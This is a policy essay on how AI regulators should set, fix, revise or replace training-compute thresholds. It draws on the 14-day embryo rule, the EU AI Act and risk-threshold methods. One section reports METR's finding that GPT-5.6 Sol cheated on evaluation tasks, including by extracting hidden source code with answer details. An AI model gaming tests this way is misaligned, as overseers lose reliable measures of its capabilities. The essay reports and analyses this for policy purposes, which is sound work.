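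Precommitment works only if the commitment lasts. President Trump revoked the federal threshold, a legislature can amend its own statute, and some AI developers have dropped their own safety commitments. Elster later became more doubtful about applying the idea of precommitment to political systems as well as individuals. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that people who write constitutions are often binding others rather than themselves. Similarly, a company that first reaches 10^26 operations in 2027 may never have agreed to the threshold.

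Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him, but the officials who chose the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023 did not know what a model trained with that much compute could do. Their successors can learn this from tests, so later judgement may be both more biased and better informed. Whether an early limit should prevail depends on whether bias or knowledge has grown more, and the argument for precommitment is not enough to decide that.

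### Public trust

*A 14-day limit for bioethics* sets out an "argument of trust". Scientific research improves people's lives and should continue, but it cannot do so without public trust, because the public pays for much of it and has to accept its results. Researchers and governments therefore have good reason to protect that trust, and one way is to adopt a compromise that takes account of opposing moral views.

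Outsiders can understand a simple line without relying on an expert's opinion of each case, and they can notice when somebody moves it. In May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed research on human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work. In the Hastings Center essay *Human Embryo Research Beyond 14 Days*, Sheetal Soni and Françoise Baylis object that the society called for public discussion but dropped the international standard without any public input. They quote Daniel Brison, a professor of clinical embryology, who had warned that without clear public support scientists risked "being accused of changing the rules out of expediency". Brison was not opposed to a later limit, but he wanted scientists to first show that the public supported the research.

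The timing of a change to a threshold affects how people see it, whatever its merits. If a government doubled its compute threshold just as a large domestic developer was about to cross it, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the government was responding to evidence or doing the developer a favour. The same increase two years earlier would look less suspicious.

Checking the line is harder in AI than the argument assumes. Anyone can count to 14, although an inspector still has to see the laboratory's records. Nobody outside a company can count the operations in a training run. An international ban would need some way to find training that nobody had declared. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They caution that the figure depends on a single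 analysis. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 chips perform about 10^19:

time to reach 10^24 = 10^24 / 10^19 = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours

time to reach 10^27 = 10^27 / 10^19 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years.

A data centre just small enough to escape notice could exceed the lowest proposed compute limit in little more than a day, but would need years to exceed the highest. The lower the limit, the more the public has to rely on inspectors. To address this, Scher and colleagues would require owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s in a declared facility. A cluster of 16 would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but inspectors would have to find every undeclared cluster above that size.

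Keeping a threshold fixed can also damage trust. The Center for Genetics and Society concedes that drivers widely ignored the US speed limit of 55 miles an hour before it was repealed. A compute threshold that plainly exempted the most dangerous models might lose public confidence in the same way.

### Slippery slopes

Jennifer Lahl, president of the campaign group Center for Bioethics and Culture, predicts in *Pushing the Limits on Embryo Research* (2021) that if the 14-day limit is extended to 28 days, it will be extended again to six weeks and then eight, until there is "no bottom". Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, raised the same worry in 2016, saying he did not know where one would stop after 14 days.

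Anyone who makes a prediction like this needs to explain why people who accept the first step would also take the next. Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, offered several explanations in "The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope", a 2003 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. He defined a slippery slope as any case in which a decision that someone likes makes others more likely to later make a decision that the person opposes.

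One of his mechanisms works through cost. After a city has paid for street cameras, adding face recognition is cheap, so people who had objected only to the expense may stop objecting. The same could happen with a compute limit. In an invented parliament of 100 members, the limit is 10^24, and any increase requires an expensive inspectorate, which could then oversee training runs of any size. Forty members want to raise the limit to 10^26. Thirty cautious members want 10^25 but prefer 10^24 to 10^26. The other 30 see no danger in either increase but refuse to pay for inspectors.

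| Members | From 10^24 straight to 10^26 | From 10^24 to 10^25 | Later, from 10^25 to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who want 10^26 | For | For | For |
| 30 cautious members | Against | For | Against |
| 30 who object to the cost | Against | Against | For, since the inspectorate now exists |
| Result | Fails, 40 to 60 | Passes, 70 to 30 | Passes, 70 to 30 |

The cautious members get the outcome they like least by voting for the change they like best. No member has changed their mind about the danger or acted irrationally. If the cautious members had foreseen the third vote, they would have opposed the increase to 10^25 as well.

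Volokh's other relevant mechanism is tolerance of small changes. People have little time for politics and may not resist a change that looks minor beside the current rule, even if they would have resisted the total change. Each step that Lahl fears adds 14 days, but the proportional increase shrinks from 100% to 50% to about 33%. Compute limits can rise faster in this way. Ten doublings multiply a limit by 1,024, which would raise the strictest limit in the treaty proposals above the loosest.

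Both mechanisms depend on conditions that a legislature can change. In the invented parliament, there is no slippery slope if the law authorises inspectors only for runs up to 10^25 and enlarging the inspectorate would cost as much again as creating it. A legislature can guard against small steps by comparing every proposal with the original limit rather than the current one. Lower costs can also lead to stricter rules, since an existing inspectorate makes it cheaper to regulate smaller models. Volokh showed how slippery slopes can occur but not how often they do. We can learn that only from the history of actual limits, such as those on embryo research and recombinant DNA.

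### The objection that the number is arbitrary

Critics of the 14-day rule have long complained that other days would work just as well. *Eroding Lines in Embryo Research and Abortion* lists alternatives including the beginning of implantation in the womb around day 5, its end around day 11, and the first heartbeat. Compute thresholds are more open to this complaint because no known event in training corresponds to any of them.

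The usual defense of a fixed threshold is that the law needs an exact number. A voting age has to fall on some day, even though nobody becomes wiser on their eighteenth birthday, and examining each citizen's maturity would be slower and easier to abuse. Supporters of the 14-day limit on embryo research similarly say that it is a tool of public policy and was never meant to mark the day an embryo gains moral status. Matthews, Iltis and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, observe that people adopted the limit as a compromise and only later came to regard it as an ethical line.

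This reply justifies having a line but not keeping the first one chosen. If 14 days is acceptable because any nearby number would have worked, then 15 would have worked too. A country that lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would still have an exact number, and developers could still tell which side of it they were on.

The reason to keep an existing threshold has to be the harm that changing it would do: lost coordination, weaker commitments, suspicion of the motive and the risk of further changes. These harms can justify keeping the threshold when two values are about equally good, as 14 and 15 days may be. They are a weaker reason when evidence shows that one value is much better. For example, a factor of ten in a compute threshold can determine whether a law covers most leading models or hardly any.

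The arguments also apply to different kinds of change. Precommitment and public trust are mainly reasons not to change a threshold just as it starts to constrain people, for those people's benefit. They are much weaker reasons against a change whose date or formula everyone accepted beforehand. A threshold that moves on a published timetable can still be a focal point, because each party knows what the others expect next. The slippery-slope argument applies even to planned changes, since people may get used to each increase and accept the next one more easily.

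## The case for revising thresholds on a schedule

Supporters of scheduled revision accept much of the case for a fixed threshold. They want regulators to apply the threshold without exceptions until a review date known in advance. At the review, regulators examine the evidence afresh and may raise, lower or keep the threshold. A developer that dislikes the threshold has to wait until the review to argue its case.

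They also argue that the effect of a compute threshold changes even when the number stays the same. A human embryo reaches the same stage at 14 days today as it did forty years ago, but a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 can do more than one trained with the same number in 2023, because developers have found better methods. The largest training runs have also grown since 2023. Pistillo and colleagues quote the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, who expected any rule of this kind to become "both overinclusive and underinclusive soon after being implemented".

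Bommasani and colleagues call this danger "ossification". Many commenters on their draft agreed that thresholds have to adapt, although they disagreed about whether compute was worth measuring at all. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend checking whether a threshold needs updating "at least every couple of months". A regulator could check that often and still change the threshold only rarely.

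### Planned adaptive regulation

Policy researchers call this approach planned adaptive regulation, or planned adaptation. According to McCray, Oye and Petersen's *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), a government must commit beforehand to re-evaluating a rule from scratch, and somebody must systematically gather new evidence for this. Some of the programmes they examined changed rules without gathering evidence, while others gathered evidence but left the rules unchanged. For example, the US highway safety agency published studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule.

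The researchers collected 32 American initiatives that others had described as reviews of existing rules, mostly in environment, health and safety. They discarded more than half because they could not confirm that the review had taken place or that it had changed anything of substance. Six of the discarded initiatives were promises to re-examine rules every two, three or five years. Only five initiatives met both conditions: air quality standards, aviation safety, the monitoring of approved drugs, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The share of all American rules with planned adaptation is probably lower than five in 32, since all 32 initiatives had some reputation for review.

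The air quality programme is the most developed of the five. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years, though the agency has often run late. A review has three stages:

1. Research staff summarise everything known about a pollutant's effects on health.
2. A committee of outside scientists checks the summary.
3. Policy officials decide whether to recommend a new limit to the head of the agency.

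All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from the people who decide what to do about it. This makes it harder for an official who wants a particular limit to adjust the science to fit.

The EPA's reviews also changed what the agency measured. Its early limits on soot and dust applied to the total weight of particles in the air. Studies then linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, so the agency switched to measuring only those below 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those below 2.5. If Congress had allowed the reviewers to change only the value, they could have tightened the original limit repeatedly without targeting the most harmful particles. A review of the 10^25 threshold that could change only the amount of training compute would have the same weakness.

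A review can also start with an event instead of a date. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the regulator that certifies aircraft, investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and recommends changes. By 2010 it had made more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities had carried out over 80% of them. An AI regulator could reopen a threshold whenever a model below it contributed to a serious incident. These reviews would find models that the threshold wrongly left out, but not models that it wrongly included.

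McCray and colleagues found no agency that had enthusiastically adopted planned adaptation on its own initiative. Officials worried that companies would not take a rule seriously if it might soon change, that revising it would look like weakness, and that reviews would use up money they needed for new rules. This is a good reason to write the review into the law. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. It found that agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval for doing so. All the agencies in the survey reported that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time, although they were judging their own work.

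### Two directions from 10^25

When a regulator reviews a compute threshold, whether to raise or lower it depends on what the threshold is for. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023, so a review three years later would take place in December 2026.

Suppose that the aim is to cover only the largest models. The threshold should then rise as fast as the largest training runs do. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four to five times a year. The institute's longer series, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites, shows growth of 1.5 billion times over fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. At five times a year, the new value would be

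10^25 × 5^3 = 10^25 × 125 = 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP.

Now suppose that the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of capability. Better methods let developers reach that level with fewer operations, so the threshold should fall. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year. Rounding it up to three gives

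10^25 / 3^3 = 10^25 / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a halving every 5 months to one every 14 months, which would put the new threshold anywhere between 6.8 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24. An improvement of six times a year, slightly faster than the quick end of that interval, would give

10^25 / 6^3 = 10^25 / 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

Doubling the assumed yearly rate therefore makes the result after three years one eighth as large. The table also lists the cost of a training run at each value, using Jack Clark's prices from March 2024.

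| Aim | Assumed yearly change | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 | Cost of reaching the final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover only the largest models | Frontier compute grows 5 times | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^27 | $1.3 billion |
| Cover only the largest models | Frontier compute grows 4 times | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^26 | $670 million |
| Cover a fixed level of capability | Methods improve 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | $390,000 |
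| Cover a fixed level of capability | Methods improve 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | $48,000 |

If growth is fivefold and improvement is threefold, the two aims lead to threshold values more than 3,000 times apart. Measuring either rate more accurately would not reconcile them, so whoever revises the threshold has to choose the aim first.

The lowest value also shows how awkward it would be to keep lowering a threshold to track a fixed level of capability. It is less than half the 10^23 operations at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, so a model could be presumed too dangerous for the ordinary rules and yet be too small to count as general-purpose. Many university laboratories could afford to train such a model. Heim and Koessler point out that better methods are therefore an argument for raising a threshold as well as for lowering it. The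 same capability now takes fewer operations, which favours lowering the threshold, but more small developers can reach any given level, and regulating them all costs both them and the regulator more.

Heim and Koessler treat the rate at which training methods improve as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. A given capability may become less dangerous if people get better at defending against misuse, for example because software companies use AI to find and repair security flaws. If defences improve as fast as training methods, the threshold could stay at 10^25. Heim and Koessler also expect a threshold that began as a precaution to rise once tests have shown that the models just above it are safe.

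Article 51(3) of the AI Act does not settle whether the threshold should track a fixed capability or the most advanced models. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", given developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The state of the art has advanced, which suggests a higher threshold. Algorithmic improvements suggest a lower one if the aim is to cover a fixed capability. More efficient hardware makes 10^25 operations cheaper but doesn't change what a model trained with them can do, and Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware efficiency reflects a misunderstanding. They read the Act as aiming at the most advanced models at any given time, because its definition of "high-impact capabilities" refers to those models and gives no date. On that reading,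 the threshold should rise.

### Five instruments

A review clause is the simplest way to schedule a revision, but it only requires someone to examine the number, not to change it. Under the American state laws, for example, agencies will send recommendations to legislatures that are free to ignore them, which could produce the same learning without changing that McCray and colleagues found at the highway safety agency. The interval between reviews also matters, because if methods improve threefold each year, a five-year cycle like the EPA's would leave a capability-based threshold 243 times too high by the next review.

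The AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold by delegated act. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts a new value. Under Article 97, the Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. This is much quicker than amending the Act. But the Commission has to act only "when necessary", and with no deadline it can put off the question indefinitely. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update. A law could give an executive body both the power to change the number and a date by which it must decide.

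California's vetoed SB 1047 would have gone some way towards this by letting a new state office update its compute thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that Congress could let a federal agency bring a new threshold into force immediately and take public comments afterwards. But a mistaken threshold would then bind developers before they could point out the mistake.

Indexing a threshold to a formula removes the need for a new decision each time, as long as the formula works. Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold that always stays ten times below the largest model's training compute. If the largest model took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If one company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise tenfold, and the law would no longer cover rival models between the old and new thresholds, although nothing about those models had changed.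 Heim and Koessler would let regulators override the formula for reasons like this. The formula also depends on reliable data about training compute, and developers such as OpenAI do not publish their totals.

Another kind of index uses effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Legislators could set the threshold at 10^25 operations "at 2023 efficiency", much as economists state prices in the dollars of a base year. But there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment. It depends on comparing old and new methods on a performance test, and different tests give different rates of improvement. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a less mechanical version, in which an expert panel lowers the limit when a new model matches earlier results on a broad set of tests with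 less compute. The paper acknowledges that the choice of suitable tests is still an open question.

A rule with a sunset date expires unless the legislature renews it, so its supporters, rather than its opponents, have to win a vote. In 1994 the United States limited new ammunition magazines to ten rounds, with a sunset after ten years. Congress did not renew the limit, and it lapsed in September 2004 without anyone having to show that ten was the wrong number. A sunset can also fail if legislators renew the rule each time without studying it. One remedy for both problems is to have the value change by default instead of disappearing. If a compute threshold automatically fell to a tenth of its level on the review date, the largest companies would have a strong interest in seeing the review completed.

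A legislature could also drop the fixed threshold and cover, for example, the five developers that used the most compute on a single model in the previous year. The regulator's workload would stay the same, and the rule would keep up with the largest models without anyone having to forecast their growth. However, a developer could no longer tell from its own records whether the law applied to it, because the answer would depend on its rivals' totals. Suppose the fifth-largest run took 2.0 × 10^26 operations and the sixth took 1.9 × 10^26. Only the fifth developer would have duties, though the two models may be equally dangerous. If a newcomer then trained a model with more compute, the law would no longer cover the fifth developer, even though its model hadn't changed. The rule suits a regulator that is short of staff much better than one that is trying to hold risk below a set level.

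### Lobbying, planning and missing data

Each review gives companies a chance to ask for a weaker rule, and large companies can afford to attend every one. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports a count by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, in which business groups had 69% of the European Commission's meetings in 2025 and non-governmental organisations had 16%. The count does not concern compute thresholds, and a meeting does not guarantee influence, but the figures suggest that the two sides would come to a review with very unequal resources. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups have been lukewarm about planned adaptation because they fear having to fight the same companies repeatedly.

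Supporters of revision reply that a law without a review date attracts pressure too, since a legislature can reopen it at any time, as New York's did with the RAISE Act before it took effect. They would also publish the criteria for a change in advance, so that outsiders could check whether a new number followed from the evidence. Published criteria protect a review from pressure only after legislators have settled what the threshold is for. Under the present wording of Article 51(3), a company that wanted a threshold of 1.25 × 10^27 could accept all the evidence and still argue that the threshold is supposed to follow the state of the art.

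Limiting the size of each change would reduce what a lobbyist could win at any one review, but the limit would have to be very loose for the threshold to keep up with AI. If a regulator could at most double or halve the threshold each year, three years of increases would raise it from 10^25 only to 8 × 10^25, about a sixteenth of what the first aim requires. Three years of cuts would lower it only to 1.25 × 10^24, more than three times what the second aim requires. Allowing a fivefold change each year would meet both aims under the main assumptions, but a single successful campaign could then remove most of the covered models from the rule's scope. Small steps also bring back Volokh's problem of changes that each look too minor to resist.

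Companies object that they cannot plan around a changing threshold. Developers decide on the compute for a large model well before they train it, and a change halfway through could impose duties for which they have no staff or budget. Advance notice is a good answer because it makes the threshold only slightly less accurate. Over six months, frontier compute grows by a factor of about 2.2 at the rate used above, and methods improve by a factor of about 1.7. Both are small compared with the 25-fold uncertainty in the capability calculation. A year's notice would increase these errors to factors of five and three.

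Advance notice of a stricter rule can also lead companies to rush to release systems before it applies. Soares describes this risk in the EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. Most systems already on the market when those rules begin to apply stay exempt unless their makers significantly change them, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that this rewards companies for releasing the riskiest systems early. Legislators could prevent a similar rush before a compute threshold is lowered by applying the new threshold to existing and new models from the same date. The notice period would then need to be long enough for companies to bring finished models into compliance.

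The shortage of data is harder to remedy. Reviewers need to know how much compute developers have used and what the resulting models can do, and most of this information belongs to the companies they regulate. McCray and colleagues argue that a review date helps produce evidence, because nobody wants to pay for research on a question the government has closed. Before the EPA's reviews of particle pollution, Congress gave the agency much more money for research than it had asked for, and independent scientists helped plan ten years of studies to fill gaps in knowledge. A government could fund AI research in the same way, but researchers would still need access to the models and to the developers' records.

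Existing reporting duties also give reviewers uneven information. The American state laws require no reports from developers below 10^26, so the agencies that advise on the threshold will learn about models it may wrongly include but very little about those it may wrongly leave out. The EU is better placed because most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that the Commission can request, even if their models are far below 10^25. To judge whether a threshold should come down, an American agency would need at least compute totals and test results from developers below it, the companies legislators meant to exempt.

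## The case for replacing compute numbers with another test

Better data on models below a compute threshold would help reviewers set its value, but only if training compute is worth measuring. Governor Newsom doubted this when he vetoed SB 1047, and so do some researchers and lawyers. In their view, a regulator that moves a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 is still sorting models by the wrong property. Some would instead test what a model can do, and others would regulate any company that spends enough on AI. The EU also lets officials judge individual models.

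### Hooker's critique of compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, accepted in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that adding compute has usually improved AI models. But the amount needed for a given result keeps falling as methods improve, and developers can also get better answers from a model with extra computation after training. Hooker pointed to Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

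Parameter counts exaggerate that difference. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, whereas Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, the smaller model took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations and the larger one 4 × 10^24. The larger model therefore used about five times as much compute, although it has more than twenty times as many parameters. That is still enough to put the weaker model above a compute threshold and the stronger one below it.

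Hooker's other main argument is that compute doesn't reliably predict what a model will be able to do. "Scaling laws", formulas that relate a model's compute to its performance, mostly predict how well it will guess the next word of a text, and are much less reliable for practical abilities. Skill at writing code has risen predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other skills have improved erratically. Many of the formulas also rely on fewer than 100 models. Without knowing which abilities appear at 10^25 operations, nobody can tell whether that is the right place for a threshold.

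Hooker argues that fixed limits work well for quantities that hardly change from year to year, such as birth weight, which hospitals use to decide which babies need extra care. For AI, she recommends a relative threshold. Each year, regulators would rank new models on an index of several measures of risk and examine the top 5% to 10%. The EU defines its poverty line in a similar way, as 60% of the median income, so that it rises with wages.

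If developers released 200 models in a year, regulators would examine between 10 and 20 of them, including some already in use. Like a rule that covers only the five largest developers, a ranking limits the regulator's workload but not the risk. Regulators would examine the top 10% even if every model were harmless, and if half the models were dangerous, they would miss most of those. If developers released another 200 weak models, regulators would have to examine twice as many, even though no new danger had appeared.

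### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

A capability threshold applies to what a model can do in tests, which is closer to the harm that lawmakers fear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted such thresholds in their own policies. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain how someone could derive them from a level of acceptable risk, as regulators in other industries do for safety rules. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The derivation has three steps:

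1. Decide how much risk is acceptable, stating both the likelihood and the severity of the harm.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the ways in which a capability could lead to that harm.
3. Use the risk model to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, given the safeguards in place.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a government accepts an added risk of 1 in 1,000 per year that a model will enable a deadly biological attack. It expects one serious attempt every ten years and thinks that half of the groups responsible would get useful help from the model. If u is the amount by which this help raises a group's chance of success, then

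added risk per year = 0.1 × 0.5 × u

and the risk reaches the limit when

u = 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

The capability threshold is the test result that corresponds to a 2-point increase in these groups' chances of success. If safeguards stopped nine in ten of the groups from getting help, the model could raise the remaining groups' chances by 20 points before the risk reached the same limit. If attempts were ten times as common, the largest acceptable increase without safeguards would fall to 0.2 points.

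Nobody knows these inputs with any precision. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A company can also choose assumptions that produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them.

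The acceptable level of risk is also open to dispute. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, limits in other industries and countries range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year. A government that copied an existing limit could therefore choose between values that differ by a factor of 100,000, while the European and American compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The method's advantage is that it makes this choice explicit, whereas a compute threshold implies an acceptable level of risk without anyone having to state it.

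### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

A test result is also a number that depends on choices. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, to calculate the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long a person would need, not how long the model runs.

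GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result two other ways. The table applies an invented rule that imposes duties on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week.

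| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given | Yes |

The rule would cover the model under either of the other two methods, but not under METR's usual one. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which helps explain why the resulting interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three results robust.

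Lawmakers could specify the scoring method in advance, but they would also have to decide how to treat uncertainty. If the rule applied whenever the upper end of the interval exceeded 40 hours, the result under METR's usual method would depend on rounding. If it applied only when the whole interval exceeded 40 hours, neither of the two published intervals would trigger it. The tasks would also need to change, because 40 hours is longer than any task in Transformer's description.

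Under METR's usual method, a model that cheats more gets a lower score. This is sensible for measuring legitimate work, but if a regulator used the method, a developer could avoid duties by releasing a less trustworthy model. A regulator worried about cyberattacks might even want to count some cheating as evidence of capability, since finding hidden code takes skill. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer that ran its own tests could also influence the result by changing the wording.

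METR had no reliable score for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still judged, from other test results supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. This is evidence that experts can assess a model when a single measurement fails, although their assessment then rests on judgement and lacks the clarity of a threshold. The assessment also depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

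### Capability tests and timing

Developers can only test a model that already exists, so capability tests lack the timing advantage that Bommasani and colleagues saw in compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes a period in which regulators could roughly predict a model's capabilities from its training inputs and prepare for them, but suggests that this period may be ending. Hooker would say that such predictions were never good enough to support an exact threshold.

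The delay matters more for some duties than for others. A company can finish its tests before it releases a model or publishes a transparency report, so a capability threshold would apply early enough for most of California's requirements. Protection against theft has to begin during training, because a thief could copy a partly trained model. A company can test intermediate versions, but a harmless version may become dangerous after two more months of training.

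### Rules that attach to the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object that capability triggers would discourage developers from looking for dangers. If discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to investigate, and the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about these abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law should cover large developers whatever their individual models can do. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

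They compare AI developers with banks. The United States regulates medicines largely product by product, because development is slow and a finished drug does not usually become more dangerous because of what the company does later. Banks change their products often, and a failure in their procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A test of one AI model would similarly miss an employee who sabotages a developer's security systems or a foreign government that steals a new training method. It might also miss the combined abilities of many small models.

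*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends that auditors examine a developer's security and decision-making as well as its models, partly because a model can cause harm before its public release. This supports duties that cover the whole company, but it does not show that spending is the best way to decide which companies should have them. The support is also not entirely independent, because Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many contributors.

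A spending threshold avoids some difficult questions about counting operations. For example, a developer may restart a failed training run from an earlier point, or use one model to generate training data for another, and the law must specify which of these operations count. The European Commission has answered part of this question by counting the operations used to generate artificial training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such questions can be answered, but they expect American states to answer them differently, so one state's law might cover a model that another's does not.

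Spending is also hard to define. Under the sample wording, research counts only if it has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad abilities comparable to human thought, so a company spending close to $1 billion could dispute which of its projects qualify. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and the authors expect lawmakers to revise it occasionally, though less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

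A spending test, like a revenue test, can miss a capable developer with a small budget. At Jack Clark's prices from March 2024, a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the compute that brings a developer under California's law, cost about $312 million. A company could pay for that run, spend as much again on staff and experiments, and remain well below a $1 billion limit. A lower limit would cover this company but also more firms that pose little danger.

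Lawmakers could instead regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would cost more and work less well against the dangers they have in mind, some of which arise during training. Their example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required impact assessments when AI affected decisions about jobs and services. On their reading, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement.

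### Designation and rebuttal under the AI Act

The EU AI Act already combines its compute threshold with judgement of individual cases. According to the Commission's published answers, the procedure for a model above 10^25 operations is as follows:

1. Before a large training run, the provider estimates how much compute the model will use.
2. Once the model exceeds the threshold, or the provider knows that it will, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission.
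3. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, for example by submitting evidence that it is less capable than the most advanced models.
4. The Commission considers the arguments. In the meantime, the provider has to meet all the duties for systemic-risk models.
5. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end from the date of acceptance. If it rejects them, the duties continue.

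Providers generally cannot rely on their safeguards to make their case, because the Commission assesses the risk the model would pose without them. A provider that gives notice during training does not yet have test results for the final model, so the Commission may consider new information when it becomes available and may set conditions for a later reassessment.

The comparison with the most advanced models makes this procedure more flexible than the number alone. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might have been among the most advanced in 2023 but far behind them three years later. Its provider could then ask for relief without waiting for the Commission to change the threshold. But each request takes up officials' time, and Bertuzzi forecasts tens of models above the threshold, so there could be many requests.

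The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. This power is meant for models that match the capabilities or impact of the most advanced ones with less training compute. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size and training data, its test results, its autonomy and use of tools, and how many people and businesses use it.

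A company could train a large "teacher" model and use its answers to train a smaller "student" with fewer than 10^25 operations. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the student might still fall under the rules, because the Act lets officials judge capability with other tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". But the Commission does not expect the student's provider to give notice or meet the extra duties until the Commission designates the model, so officials must first find out what the model can do some other way.

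Case-by-case judgement would be harder to defend as the only test. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that compute is a poor measure of danger, but they also argue that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty for developers. Embryo research has moved towards case-by-case review. However, embryo laboratories propose one project at a time, whereas an AI developer may commit hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone can examine the result. The EU limits this uncertainty by keeping a compute threshold as a starting point.

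### Compute as a first filter

Many critics of compute thresholds would still keep them as the kind of filter Pistillo and colleagues recommend. Koessler and colleagues would then use capability tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls the debate over which kind of threshold is better "misguided", because capability tests supplement a compute threshold.

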